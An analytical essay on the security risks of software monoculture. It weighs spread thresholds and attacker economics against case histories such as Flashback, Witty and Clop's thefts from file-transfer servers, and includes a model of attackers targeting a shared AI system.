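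A backup machine protects against a random breakdown, but if it has the same flaw as the original, the same attack brings down both. Only a different kind of machine would survive, and there were few of those. The report put Windows at 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, or over 97% by another count.

The rest of the case was about Microsoft. Geer and colleagues argued that the company kept its dominance by tying its programs to its operating system, so that a firm that needed Office also needed Windows. They said this tying made the software more complex and therefore less secure. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Since Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, they estimated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate is weak because they applied a rule of thumb instead of counting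 flaws. They had better evidence that users couldn't keep up with patches. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch every six days, and the patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) called on governments to let no operating system exceed 50% of the machines in government or in any critical industry, but gave no basis for the 50% figure. It also called for Microsoft to publish its interface specifications and offer equally good versions of Office for Linux and the Mac, and for users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them. It opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies and leave everyone's computers as alike as before.

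### The case for uniform systems

Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, objected that "essentially the same software" is a vague term because it covers many versions and configurations. Schneier, one of the seven authors, later conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), noting that the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Two Windows PCs can have different patches, antivirus programs, firewalls and settings, any of which may stop an attack. Market share is therefore an upper limit on how many machines one attack can work on, and the true number may be a hundred times smaller.

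Variety also costs money. Aucsmith wrote in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange in IEEE Security & Privacy, that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers. He added that a company with several systems would have to write its own applications for each. He compared such companies to airlines, which don't buy many types of aircraft just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. Scott Charney of Microsoft made the same comparison when he debated Geer at the USENIX conference in June 2004. According to an audience member's account, cdevers's *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), Charney said Southwest Airlines knew that regulators might ground its only type of plane and accepted the risk.

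These replies treat uniformity as a risk worth taking. A better reply is that uniform systems can be safer. In 2007 the US Air Force was moving its desktop computers to a single standard set of software, and it asked outside experts whether this was wise. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), by Fred Schneider of Cornell University (not Bruce Schneier), reported their conclusions. Many attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up. Experts can set up one configuration with great care, but if every machine is different, some are almost certain to be set up wrong. A monoculture therefore defends against attacks on configuration, though it makes attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging. The experts believed that configuration attacks were more common, but nobody gave them data on this.

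They advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add variety automatically. Windows Vista already did some of this by loading parts of the operating system at random memory locations, so an attack written for one machine would often fail on the next. The attacked program usually crashes instead, which is bad if it has to keep running but better than a break-in. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defended the same approach. That combination is an attractive answer to Aucsmith's objection about cost, because administrators still manage identical machines and only the details an attacker relies on vary.

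Schneier and Charney also doubted that a realistic amount of variety would help much. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, but a company might manage only two operating systems, which Schneier thought was "little better than one". Charney pointed out that an attacker could hit both at once. He added that Slammer had slowed the internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of its machines, so protection would take millions of operating systems.

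### When an outbreak keeps growing

Whether Charney was right depends on the spread threshold. Suppose each infected machine contacts *k* others at random before somebody cleans it up, and a share *s* of all machines is compatible with the worm. Each infection then leads to *ks* new ones on average, so the outbreak grows only if

*ks* > 1, or *s* > 1/*k*.

If *k* = 10 and 5% of machines are compatible, 100 infected machines infect 50 more, those infect 25, and the outbreak dies out after about 200 infections in total. If 20% are compatible, the same 100 machines infect 200 more, those infect 400, and so on until the worm starts to run short of new machines to infect.

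The same assumptions show where it stops. Let *z* be the fraction of compatible machines that the worm eventually infects. Each machine then receives *ksz* contacts from infected ones on average, and with random contacts the chance of receiving none is *e*^(−*ksz*). The machines that escape are the ones that receive none, so *z* = 1 − *e*^(−*ksz*). For *k* = 10 this gives:

| Share of machines compatible | *ks* | Compatible machines infected | All machines infected |
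|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | almost none | almost none |
| 12% | 1.2 | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 2 | 80% | 16% |
| 40% | 4 | 98% | 39% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Just above the threshold, damage rises much faster than market share. Going from 12% to 20% roughly quadruples the number of infections. Above about 40%, damage grows only in proportion to share. A 50% cap on any one system would not have prevented an outbreak here, but it would have limited the damage to half the machines.

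A worm's spread depends as much on *k*, the number of machines each infected machine contacts before it is cleaned, as on *s*, the share of machines the worm can infect. If administrators of a uniform network clean up so quickly that *k* is 1, a worm that can infect 90% of their machines still dies out, because *ks* is 0.9, which is below 1. In a badly run mixed network where *k* is 5, a worm that can infect only 30% of the machines keeps spreading, because *ks* is 1.5. So if uniform systems are easier to patch and clean, a monoculture can be safer than a mixed network.

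For fast worms the threshold was so low that market share hardly mattered. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and the number doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, and only about one in 57,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses led to a victim. But the doubling time implies that an infected machine needed only about 12 seconds, on average, to find the next one. Defenders would have had to clean up each machine faster than that to stop the outbreak. Charney was right that no practical mix of operating systems would have put Slammer below the threshold. Variety would only have reduced the number of machines it could infect. The Witty worm of 2004 spread through a population even smaller than Slammer's.

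### The 43% result

At the 2004 debate, Geer said that system-wide failures become much more likely once one system has more than 50% of the total, or "possibly, 43%". The second number came from a simulation at George Mason University, which Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues described in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*. They generated a network of 12,000 nodes in which a few nodes had many connections and most had few, as on the internet. They picked 1% of the nodes at random, made them a different type, and released an attack that could infect only that type. After it had spread, they counted the nodes that had lost all their connections. They repeated this with 2%, then 3%, up to 100%.

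The number of disconnected nodes rose steadily until the vulnerable type made up 43% of the network, then jumped almost vertically. When the researchers made the best-connected nodes vulnerable first, the jump came at about 17%.

At 43%, the loss of infected nodes cut off large parts of the network, including nodes that the attack couldn't infect. This isn't the threshold for spread, because the attack was already spreading at much lower shares. Gorman and colleagues warned that their results were not "hard numbers" and could vary widely with the shape of the network and the type of attack. The 43% figure also isn't comparable to Microsoft's share of desktop computers, because desktop PCs don't normally carry other people's traffic.

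Geer made roughly that mistake in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005). He estimated that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35% ran Linux, which leaves 35% for Windows. He put the chance of a cascade failure among these laptops at approximately zero and said that this matched the George Mason result. But if each infected laptop reached ten others, Windows' 35% share would be three and a half times the spread threshold.

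The simulation paper suggested antitrust policy as one possible response to a lack of diversity. The George Mason team later cleared Windows, but only in a narrow sense, in the policy report that Geer cited for the 43%. The internet research firm Netcraft quoted the report's conclusion that Microsoft "wouldn't qualify" as a national security threat if the test was catastrophic failure of the network, because its monoculture was not at the core. Microsoft had 97% of desktops but only 21% of web servers. The team wrote that the core would keep running "even if there is nobody left to send traffic". Cisco did have a monoculture at the core, with 85% of routers, but the team thought routers were less vulnerable to attacks that spread by themselves.

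Attacks on a platform could also do a lot of harm when its share was well below 43%. *Diversity as defense* (2004), a message to a mailing list for network operators that appears to be Gorman's, noted that Microsoft software ran on only 23 to 24% of internet servers when the Code Red worm attacked it. CAIDA counted more than 359,000 machines infected in a day. The writer concluded that going after Microsoft "would not accomplish much".

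### One infection among 5,000 machines

Geer's 2005 article also asked how small the risk to each machine has to be before a whole company is reasonably safe. Let *x* be the chance that a given machine catches an infection from outside over some period, and *y* the number of machines. If the risks are independent, the chance that every machine escapes is (1 − *x*)^*y*, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. Setting this to one half gives

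*x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*).

For 5,000 machines, *x* is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000 machines, it is about 1 in 144,000. Geer assumed that one infection inside a company spreads to all its machines, so a company with 5,000 PCs has an even chance of losing them all even though any one PC is very unlikely to be the first infected. He applied the same figure to web browsing. If each of the 5,000 employees visits one random website out of 25 million, about 3,400 infected sites would give the company an even chance of losing every PC.

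(His article also estimated that attackers controlled about 15% of the world's PCs. That is too high by a factor of ten on his own figures. If attackers capture 30,000 machines a day and keep each for 100 days, they hold 3 million, which is 1.5% of 200 million.)

The formula has no term for monoculture. If the 5,000 machines ran ten different operating systems and each had the same risk, the chance of at least one infection would still be 50%. Monoculture enters the calculation through the assumption that one infection takes down every machine. If the company splits its machines into two halves that can't infect each other, each half has a 29% chance of an infection, and the chance of losing both is under 9%. The expected loss falls from 50% of the machines to 29%. But the chance of losing at least one half is still 50%, so the split doesn't help a company that can't operate without both.

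Geer's calculation estimates the size of the damage but doesn't explain why anyone would attack the company. The spread threshold doesn't explain this either, since it describes what happens after someone has released a worm. Slammer shows that an attack's effects and the attacker's motive are separate questions, because it had no malicious payload and so no way to earn money from the machines it infected.

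The people in this dispute said a little about attackers' motives. Geer made the market-share claim in his exchange with Aucsmith, writing that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop "draws a near-monopoly of the attacks", but he gave no figures. A column in Communications of the ACM suggested that monoculture gives attackers more incentive because the results are more spectacular. That might motivate vandals, but it has little to do with profit. If the market-share claim is right, dividing the market among several medium-sized platforms could draw attacks to all of them, but attackers would have to build several attacks to reach the same number of people.

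### A threshold number of agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models the damage and the attacker's choice of target together. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. They consider *K* agents at banks and other firms that all depend on one shared system, such as an AI model. An attacker can target either the shared system or a single target elsewhere.

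An attack on the shared system does harm *M* to each agent, or *MK* in total. The attacker values each unit of harm at *λ*, pays *c*₁ to carry out the attack, and expects a penalty *P* from the risk that someone traces it. The single target offers harm *v* at a cost of *c*₂, with negligible risk of punishment. The shared system is the better choice if

*λMK* − *c*₁ − *P* > *λv* − *c*₂.

Solving for *K* gives what Nagaraj and Lee call the magnet threshold:

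*K** = (*c*₁ + *P* − *c*₂ + *λv*) / (*λM*).

As a hypothetical example, let harm be money that goes to the attacker, so that *λ* is 1. Breaking into the shared system costs $2 million, the expected penalty is worth another $1 million, and each agent yields $100. The attacker could instead target a company that yields $500,000 and costs $100,000 to attack. The threshold for switching to the shared system, *K**, is then $3.4 million divided by $100, or 34,000 agents. The attack on the shared system would break even at 30,000 agents, and the other 4,000 make up for the $400,000 that the attacker could have earned from the company.

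For an attacker who cares a lot about doing harm and little about cost or punishment, *K** falls towards *v*/*M*, which is 5,000 agents in this example. In Nagaraj and Lee's own illustration, the threshold is 35.8 agents for an attacker who wants profit and fears punishment, and 4.7 for one who wants disruption. They chose the inputs to show how the formula behaves, so neither number is an estimate.

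They then let the attacker choose how much effort to make. If effort gets steadily more expensive, the probability of attack that is best for the attacker rises in proportion to *K*, the number of agents on one system. The harm from an attack also rises in proportion to *K*, so expected harm grows with the square of *K* until an attack is certain. Geer's argument includes only the increase in harm, because it leaves the chance of an attack fixed.

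Nagaraj and Lee also make Charney's objection precise. In one of their simulations, an outbreak reaches 80% of the agents, and splitting the agents into four isolated groups cuts that to 20%. But if an attacker can plant the attack in all four groups, the outbreak reaches 80% again. Separate groups therefore protect much less if one stolen password gives access to all of them.

They worry most about attacks by states or saboteurs. In another of their examples, 5% of attackers want disruption and succeed 80% of the time, so successful sabotage makes up only 4% of cases but all of the worst ones. They conclude that past incidents, mostly committed by people after money, are a poor guide to the worst that could happen. That concern is sensible for a bank regulator, but it makes the model less useful for predicting mass crime.

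The formula fits a mass attacker badly in two ways. First, it lets the attacker's gain grow without limit as *K* grows, although Nagaraj and Lee describe a profit-seeker's gain as bounded. If a shortage of money mules limits the haul in the example to $2 million, the attack can't repay its $3 million cost however many agents there are, so there is no threshold. Second, the alternative target is a single victim, whereas a mass attacker would more likely consider another shared system. If two systems cost the same to attack and yield the same amount per agent, the attacker picks the larger one.

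Nobody has tested the theorem against real attackers. Nagaraj and Lee say they have not calibrated the attacker's aims, costs or abilities. Their simulation reproduces *K** to the nearest whole agent, but it applies the same inequality as the theorem, so it checks only the algebra. The theorem also assumes that one attack reaches every agent on the shared system and harms each equally. Agents built on the same model can differ in their tools and settings, and experiments have to measure how alike they are. Suppose the attack in the example works on one agent in four, and only one in ten of those can reach any money. If the attacker still takes $100 from each agent that can, the average yield per agent falls to $2.50 and the threshold rises from 34,000 agents to 1.36 million.

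## Case histories: Macs, and small platforms that were attacked anyway

### Viruses before there was money in them

Viruses were infecting Macs long before criminals could make money from malware. TechRadar's *Macs and malware* dates Elk Cloner, the first virus for personal computers, to 1982. The virus spread among Apple II machines and displayed a short poem at every 50th start-up. The Macintosh went on sale in 1984 and soon had viruses of its own. In 1988, MacMag displayed a message of peace and then erased itself. A year later, WDEF infected Macs as soon as someone inserted an infected floppy disk.

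The Mac had a small share of the market then too, but that did little to stop viruses that spread by floppy disk. In a university lab or design studio with nothing but Macs, almost every machine a disk went into was compatible, so the proportion of compatible machines was far above the spread threshold. The people who wrote these viruses also spent nothing on them but their own time, so they didn't need to make money from them. A small share therefore doesn't protect a platform from people who write viruses for fun or attention, though it might still protect it from mass attackers, who need a profit.

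Mac malware became rare in the early 2000s. Kaspersky's count rose from practically none in 2003 to about 250 in April 2012, according to the Forbes article that MacSurfer carried. Nagel's *Macs Vulnerable to Malware* (2008) reports that the little malware that existed for OS X before 2007 mostly stayed in researchers' labs. MacTech's *Windows dominates OS market on the Web* (2003) put the Mac's share of worldwide usage at only 1.49%. MacRumors' *Mac Market Share Update* (2006) put its share of sales in early 2006 at 2.0% to 2.3% worldwide and about 3.5% in the United States.

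That fits the market-share claim, but more than market share had changed. Apple had replaced the old operating system with one on which the old viruses didn't work, and people had stopped passing floppy disks around. The scarcity of malware in those years could also be credited to Apple's engineering.

### 43 cents a Mac

Organised gangs first targeted Mac users for money in 2007, according to a Sophos report that Nagel describes. One of their early tools was a Trojan disguised as a codec, software needed to play a video. It changed the Mac's settings for looking up web addresses, so that the criminals could send its owner to fake sites and collect card numbers. An expert quoted in Scientific American said the same simple trick worked "time and time again on Windows users".

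Fake security software followed in January 2008 with MacSweeper. Its makers were careless enough that its website also "scanned" Windows PCs and reported problems in folders that exist only on Macs. Naraine (2008), in *Mac Malware Arrives with Market Share Gains*, saw the program as confirmation that the Mac had reached a tipping point.

The best evidence of what a Mac was worth to criminals comes from the following year. Dmitry Samosseiko of Sophos had studied Russian affiliate networks, which pay people to lure victims to fake pharmacies, watches and antivirus software. One site, Mac-codec.com, had offered affiliates 43 cents for each installation of its software on a Mac, according to *Infected Mac Computers Worth 43 Cents in Cyber-underworld* (Prince, 2009). The going rate for Windows was 50 to 55 cents, Samosseiko said in an interview quoted in *About those gangs of Russian hackers targeting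 Macs* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009).

So a Mac fetched roughly 80% as much as a PC. Using that ratio in O'Donnell's equation raises the switching threshold from 16.7% to about 19% or 20%, a small change given the threshold's other uncertainties.

The price per installation is a poor measure of the size of the business, though. Suppose an affiliate attracts 100,000 visitors, of whom 90,000 use Windows and 5,000 use Macs, and one in a hundred installs the software. The 900 Windows installations bring in $468 at 52 cents each, while the 50 Mac installations bring in $21.50 at 43 cents each. The affiliate would take the extra $21.50, since the Mac users were visiting anyway, but somebody has to build and maintain the Mac software.

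Mac-codec.com was operating in January and February 2009 and disappeared soon afterwards. Samosseiko suspected that it "wasn't commercially viable". He also said he came across such Mac networks extremely rarely, and a researcher at Symantec told Prince that the company had seen no advertisements for hijacked Macs. If Samosseiko was right, this is a rare recorded case of a criminal business testing a small platform and giving up. But he was guessing, and criminal websites also disappear when hosting companies shut them down.

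The next attempt came in 2011, when fake antivirus software called MacDefender obtained some users' credit card details. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky, quoted by TechRadar, thought it was no coincidence that sellers of fake antivirus software first explored the Mac in the year its world market share passed 5%, a 15-year high. But MacSweeper had appeared three years earlier. F-Secure, a rival antivirus company, thought that Mac malware came in "bubble economies", with opportunists producing new threats in bursts, and Mac-codec.com matches that description fairly well.

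In 2011 a SecurityWeek columnist was still sceptical, counting about a hundred samples of Mac malware against 50 million for Windows. The Windows figure was inflated because criminals constantly repackaged the same program to get past antivirus software, and each new package counted as a sample. The columnist also thought that gangs would go to Android before the Mac, since makers had sold 67 million Android phones in 2010 alone and there were only about 50 million Mac users. Within a year one gang had infected more than half a million Macs.

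### Flashback

The malware was Flashback, which Kaspersky called Flashfake. Securelist's *The anatomy of Flashfake. Part 1* traces it to September 2011, when it was a fake installer for Adobe's Flash Player and infected a Mac only if the user agreed to install it. In February 2012 its operators began to exploit flaws in Java, a system that lets the same program run on Windows and Macs. After that, just visiting a malicious website could infect a Mac.

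Attackers had broken into 30,000 to 100,000 WordPress sites, about 85% of them in the United States. Code on these sites sent each visitor to a criminal traffic service, apparently Russian, which checked the visitor's operating system and browser and chose a page with attacks designed for them.

Doctor Web (2012), a Russian antivirus company, announced on April 4 that the Flashback malware had infected more than 550,000 Macs. Its analysts had redirected the infected machines' reports to their own servers and counted the identifiers in them. They raised the number to over 600,000 later that day, according to eWeek's *Mac Botnet Infects More Than 600,000 Apple Computers*. Some people doubted the figure, so Kaspersky's researchers worked out which web address the infected Macs would contact on April 6, registered it, and recorded over 600,000 different machines, as MacSurfer's *Second source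 confirms* describes. Kaspersky Lab put the total at more than 748,000 by the end of April, though only 112,528 were still active in May.

About one Mac in a hundred was infected. The evidence for this count is unusually good because two companies logged the machines directly and got similar results.

How much the operators earned is much less certain. Flashback hijacked clicks on Google's advertisements so that the operators, not Google, would receive the payment. Symantec's *OSX.Flashback.K motivation behind malware* estimated that this could bring in about $10,000 a day. Symantec extrapolated that figure from a botnet of 25,000 machines that might have earned $450 a day, and did not measure Flashback's own income.

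MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012) summarised Symantec's later analysis of Flashback's clicks. Over three weeks the infected Macs displayed 10 million advertisements, their owners clicked on nearly 400,000, and the operators earned $14,000. Only about 10,000 of the Macs had received the part of the program that hijacked clicks. The operators apparently never collected the money, because they couldn't complete the checks that advertising networks make before paying.

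If the operators had been paid, they would have earned 2.3 cents for each of the 600,000 infected Macs. Selling the machines at the wholesale prices Herley cites would have brought in $60,000 to $108,000. But the operators' income would have come from only 10,000 working machines, at $1.40 each over three weeks, so a competent gang with the same botnet might have made a lot. Symantec thought millions of dollars a year were possible, but that assumes the machines stay infected, and most were no longer infected by May.

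So the largest outbreak in the Mac's history was probably a commercial failure. It shows that somebody expected attacking Macs to be profitable, but not that it was.

### The forecast against the record

Flashback came when the Mac had a share of about 11%, which made O'Donnell's forecast of about 16% look wrong. But that 11% is close to Apple's share of new computers sold in the United States, which Gartner put at 10.6% for the first quarter of 2012, down from 12.9% two quarters before (MacRumors, *Apple Holds Third-Place Ranking Among U.S. PC Manufacturers in 1Q 2012*, 2012). Counting machines in use gives different answers. The research firm Net Applications put the Mac's share of web traffic at 13.7% in the United States and 6.45% worldwide (Elmer-DeWitt, *Mac’s share of Web traffic hits 13.7% in U.S., 6.45% worldwide*, 2011).

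Solving O'Donnell's equation for the effectiveness of Windows antivirus gives the level at which each of these shares would be exactly the switching threshold. If the Mac's share is *s*, that level is (1 − 2*s*)/(1 − *s*).

| Measure of the Mac's share | Share | Attacks that Windows antivirus would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| World market, 2011 (Kaspersky's estimate) | 5% | 95% |
| Web use worldwide, September 2011 | 6.45% | 93% |
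| US sales, early 2012 | 10.6% | 88% |
| US web use, September 2011 | 13.7% | 84% |
| Web use in the highest country TUAW cited, early 2011 | 17.6% | 79% |

O'Donnell had assumed antivirus performance of 80%. His forecast was right by the last measure, off by four percentage points of antivirus performance by American web use, and badly off by Kaspersky's measure. Apple had passed Greenberg's revised threshold of 6.5% years earlier by American sales, as Greenberg wrote, but the Mac had only just reached it by Net Applications' worldwide count.

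Even one firm's figures can be hard to compare over time. Net Applications reported a record Mac share of 8.28% in September 2008, as Elmer-DeWitt (2008) noted in *Mac ‘market share’ hits record 8.28%*. Three years later, the firm reported 6.45% as another record, probably because it had changed how it weighted countries.

The American web figure is the most suitable one for Flashback. The operators infected people who visited hacked websites, most of them American, so the relevant measure is the share of visits made on a Mac. Of the infected machines in Doctor Web's count, 56.6% were in the United States, 19.8% in Canada, 12.8% in Britain and 6.1% in Australia. Computerwoche had singled out Switzerland and Luxembourg along with the United States for their high Mac shares in 2011, but neither was among the four countries with the most infected machines, because a high share in a small country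 still means few Macs.

Calling this a near miss is misleading because O'Donnell's equation describes attackers who must choose between platforms. Flashback's operators paid to use a service that sorted visitors by operating system. Whoever ran that service could make money from both Windows and Mac visitors, so they had no reason to wait until Macs were worth more than PCs. The relevant threshold for such a business is break-even, where the extra income from Macs covers the extra cost of attacking them.

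This also weakens the explanation that better antivirus on Windows drove criminals to the Mac. Nobody has produced evidence that Flashback's operators had been losing money on Windows. They did avoid protected Macs, though. Before installing itself fully, Flashback checked for several antivirus programs, the Little Snitch firewall and Apple's developer tools, and deleted itself if it found any of them. That fits O'Donnell's assumption that few Mac users had protection, since the operators could skip all those who did and still have enough targets.

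The evidence that Apple's slow patching contributed is more direct. Oracle, which owns Java, fixed the most important flaw in February 2012. Apple insisted on preparing its own version of each fix and released this one in early April, 48 days later by Greenberg's count. (Symantec puts the delay at six weeks. Scientific American puts it at about three months, because it dates Oracle's fix to January and Apple's to April 12.) Doctor Web found that the attackers began using this flaw only after March 16, about a month after Oracle's fix. If Apple had taken four weeks instead of seven, up-to-date Macs would have been safe from it.

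But Apple had been just as slow before. Securelist lists a Java flaw that Apple fixed in June 2009, 62 days after Oracle's patch, and nothing like Flashback happened then. A long delay made an attack possible, but it wasn't a reason for attackers to launch one.

By 2012, attackers no longer had to build most of the attack specially for the Mac. The flaws were in Java, and criminals had already done much of the work of exploiting them on Windows. The hacked WordPress sites and the traffic service would have delivered visitors using any kind of computer. Savage had seen the Windows malware trade as a source of inertia, but some of it turned out to be usable against Macs too. This seems the best of the explanations, because investigators found the shared parts. Those parts would have mattered much less without the delay in patching, and perhaps not at all if Macs had still accounted for only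 1.5% of web use.

### Rented password stealers

Flashback didn't lead to a surge of similar attacks on Macs. For most of the 2010s, the malware that reached Macs in bulk was adware, which shows unwanted advertisements and earns its operators little from each machine. The larger change came in 2023, when criminals began renting out Mac malware that steals passwords.

In April of that year the security company Cyble found a seller on Telegram offering Atomic macOS Stealer for $1,000 a month. The program asks for the user's password in a window that imitates one of Apple's. It then copies saved passwords, card details, browser cookies (which can let a thief into an account without a password) and cryptocurrency wallet files. Customers get a control panel and don't need to know Mac programming. By early 2024 the price had risen to $3,000 a month, according to Malwarebytes. Competitors had appeared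 by that summer, including Cthulhu Stealer at $500 a month and Banshee at $3,000.

RedLine, a popular stealer for Windows, had rented for between $100 and $200. In 2009 criminals paid less for an infected Mac than for an infected PC, but fifteen years later some were paying many times more for Mac stealers than for Windows ones. Mac owners may have become more lucrative victims. It is also possible that few people could write good Mac malware, so they could charge high prices.

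The number of victims is much harder to establish. Palo Alto Networks said its detections of Mac stealers doubled between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and CrowdStrike said it blocked a variant of Atomic at more than 300 customers in the summer of 2025. Both figures cover only those companies' own customers. There seems to be no public count of infected Macs like the one for Flashback. Doctor Web could count the Macs infected with Flashback because they kept reporting to their operators, but a stealer can finish in minutes and leave nothing running. Objective-See's *The Mac Malware of 2025* (2026), the tenth in a yearly series, catalogues that year's new Mac malware, but such a list doesn't show how many victims each program had.

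The Mac's share over the same years is easier to find.

| Period | Mac share of world PC sales (IDC) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.4% |
| 2024 | 8.7% |
| 2025 | 9.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.5% |

The first figure comes from IDC (2025). The next two come from Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*, and the last comes from Mendes (2026), *Mac shipments drop 11% in Q3 as global PC market slides 20%*. The Mac's share can rise even when Apple sells fewer Macs, as it did in the quarter Mendes covers, because other companies' sales fell further.

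A rise of 0.3 percentage points a year can't by itself explain a doubling of detections in three months. In the United States, Apple's share of personal computer sales even fell while the stealers were spreading, from 16.1% in the last quarter of 2023 (MacDailyNews, *Apple’s Mac takes 16.1% share of U.S. personal computer market in Q423*, 2024) to 14.9% a year later (MacTech, *The Mac now has 9.8% of the global PC market*, 2025).

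StatCounter's figures could support O'Donnell's threshold of 16.7%, but IDC's do not. StatCounter, which measures visits to websites, put the Mac at 17.1% of desktop computers worldwide in March 2023 and 17.79% in April, according to MacTech's *Both macOS and iOS usage are growing in popularity* (2023). By that measure, the Mac was just past the threshold in the month that Cyble reported Atomic, but by IDC's it was only halfway there. Apple has also since built malware scanning into the system, which raises the threshold.

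Cryptocurrency is a more convincing reason for the interest in Macs. As with ransomware payments, a thief who empties a wallet doesn't need a money mule. Suppose five infected Macs in a thousand hold a wallet with $2,000 that a thief can take. The average infected Mac is then worth $10, and someone renting the malware for $3,000 a month covers the rent with 300 infections. Flashback's operators, who made 2.3 cents per infected Mac, would have needed about 130,000. The renter would also have to pay for advertisements or hacked websites to reach victims, but 300 is a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of Macs in use.

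But people had kept valuable cryptocurrency on Macs for years before 2023, so that value doesn't explain the timing. Malware rental explains it better, because attackers no longer had to build their own tools, the obstacle Tikkanen had described in 2012. The most likely explanation is that cryptocurrency made Mac users worth robbing and rental let many more criminals try. Since the same rented products also stole cryptocurrency, we can't tell from the record how much each factor contributed.

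### Twelve thousand firewalls

The Mac was never a very small platform, since it had millions of users even at 2% of sales. The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked a much smaller one, with about 12,000 machines.

The Witty worm exploited a flaw in firewall software from Internet Security Systems, which had announced the flaw only a day earlier. Only about one internet address in 358,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, but CAIDA, a research group, found that Witty reached almost all of these machines within about 45 minutes. Around 110 machines were already sending out the worm in the first ten seconds, which suggests that its author had prepared a list of targets or broken into some machines beforehand.

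The worm got in through the firewall that each owner had taken the trouble to install. Each infected machine then sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random part of its own disk, and repeated this until the damage made it crash.

The Witty worm earned its author nothing, and it destroyed the machines that a criminal would have rented out. At the wholesale prices Herley cites, 12,000 infected machines would have sold for about $1,200 to $2,200, hardly enough to make the worm worth writing for money. Like the floppy-disk viruses, Witty shows that an outbreak can happen on a rare platform. This doesn't contradict the claim about mass attackers, because Witty's author was not one of them.

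### File-transfer servers

The Clop gang, which extorts money from companies, attacked platforms even smaller than the one Witty attacked. It targeted products that companies use to exchange files too large or too sensitive for email. A server of this kind has to accept connections from outside, and it may hold payrolls, medical records and contracts, so a thief who gets in doesn't have to search the whole company for something worth stealing.

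In December 2020 attackers began to exploit flaws in the File Transfer Appliance, a 20-year-old product that Accellion was about to retire. Accellion said about 300 customers still used it. Fewer than 100 were victims, and fewer than 25 appeared to have lost a significant amount of data. The victims included the law firm Jones Day and the supermarket chain Kroger. The ransomware group Clop threatened to publish stolen files on its website unless the victims paid.

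There is no reliable public total for what the victims paid. But if two had paid $1 million each, the attack would have brought in almost $7,000 per customer of Accellion's product. A gang could spend a lot on finding flaws in a product with 300 customers and still make a profit.

The attack on MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software product, was larger. In late May 2023 Clop used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw to steal files from MOVEit servers. Internet scans had found roughly 2,500 to 3,000 of these servers. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million people whose data was stolen. Clop didn't rob every server, but one server often held files from many organisations, so there were about as many victims as servers. The BBC and British Airways, for example, lost employees' data through a company that ran their payrolls.

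That July, Coveware, a business that negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, estimated that Clop might earn $75 million to $100 million from MOVEit. Most victims refused to pay, and nearly all the money would come from a few that paid very large sums. Coveware made the estimate before the campaign was over. Divided among all the exposed servers, the total comes to between $25,000 and $40,000 per server.

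| Platform | Copies in use | What attackers reached | Attackers' income per copy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac, 2012 (Flashback) | about 60 million | over 600,000 Macs | a fortieth of a cent, probably never collected |
| Firewalls, 2004 (Witty) | about 12,000 | nearly all | nothing |
| Accellion's appliance, 2020–21 | about 300 | under 100 customers | no reliable figure |
| MOVEit, 2023 | about 2,500 to 3,000 | over 2,700 organisations | $25,000 to $40,000 |

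These thefts show that there is no number of users or market share below which mass attackers leave every platform alone. Accellion's 300 customers would be too few to register in any survey of the world's software.

These cases are consistent with attackers needing a minimum total value, meaning the number of copies multiplied by what an average copy brings in. If an attack costs $500,000 to prepare, it breaks even at 17 servers that bring in $30,000 each. At 2.3 cents per infected machine, Flashback's operators would have needed over 21 million infections.

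The figure of 17 is too optimistic for the attacker, because that average depends on a few huge payments. If one server in a hundred leads to a paying victim, a gang that attacks only 17 servers has an 84% chance of earning nothing. As with Herley's point about criminals who run out of money, a platform with few users can be profitable on average and still be a bad choice for a gang that can afford only one attempt.

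The thefts don't fit a switching threshold very well either. Clop exploited Accellion's appliance, then GoAnywhere in early 2023 (Clop claimed 130 victims), MOVEit a few months later, and Cleo's file-transfer software at the end of 2024. It could rob the users of one product and move on to the next in whatever order it found usable flaws, so it didn't have to decide which product was best. An AI agent with a few thousand business customers could be in a similar position to MOVEit if it can read their payroll files.

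The market-share claim might still hold within a single product category. MOVEit had a tiny share of the world's computers but a respectable share of the market for file-transfer products, and Clop may have preferred it to smaller rivals for that reason. Testing this would require a list of all such products, including those Clop never attacked, with the number of customers each had.

### Platforms nobody attacked

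No such list exists for any of these cases, which is the main reason to be careful with them. Thefts from the users of an obscure product make the news and turn the product into an example, while obscure products that attackers leave alone go unreported. The thefts also don't show how many similar products Clop could have chosen from when it picked its four. If there were eight, being small gave little protection, but if there were 400, being small was nearly as good a defence as Mac users used to believe.

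These histories also include fewer independent cases than they seem to. One gang carried out most of the famous file-transfer thefts, so those thefts may reflect that gang's skills and habits more than the economics of small platforms. Flashback is the only Mac outbreak of its size, and a theory with a few adjustable numbers can always explain one outbreak.

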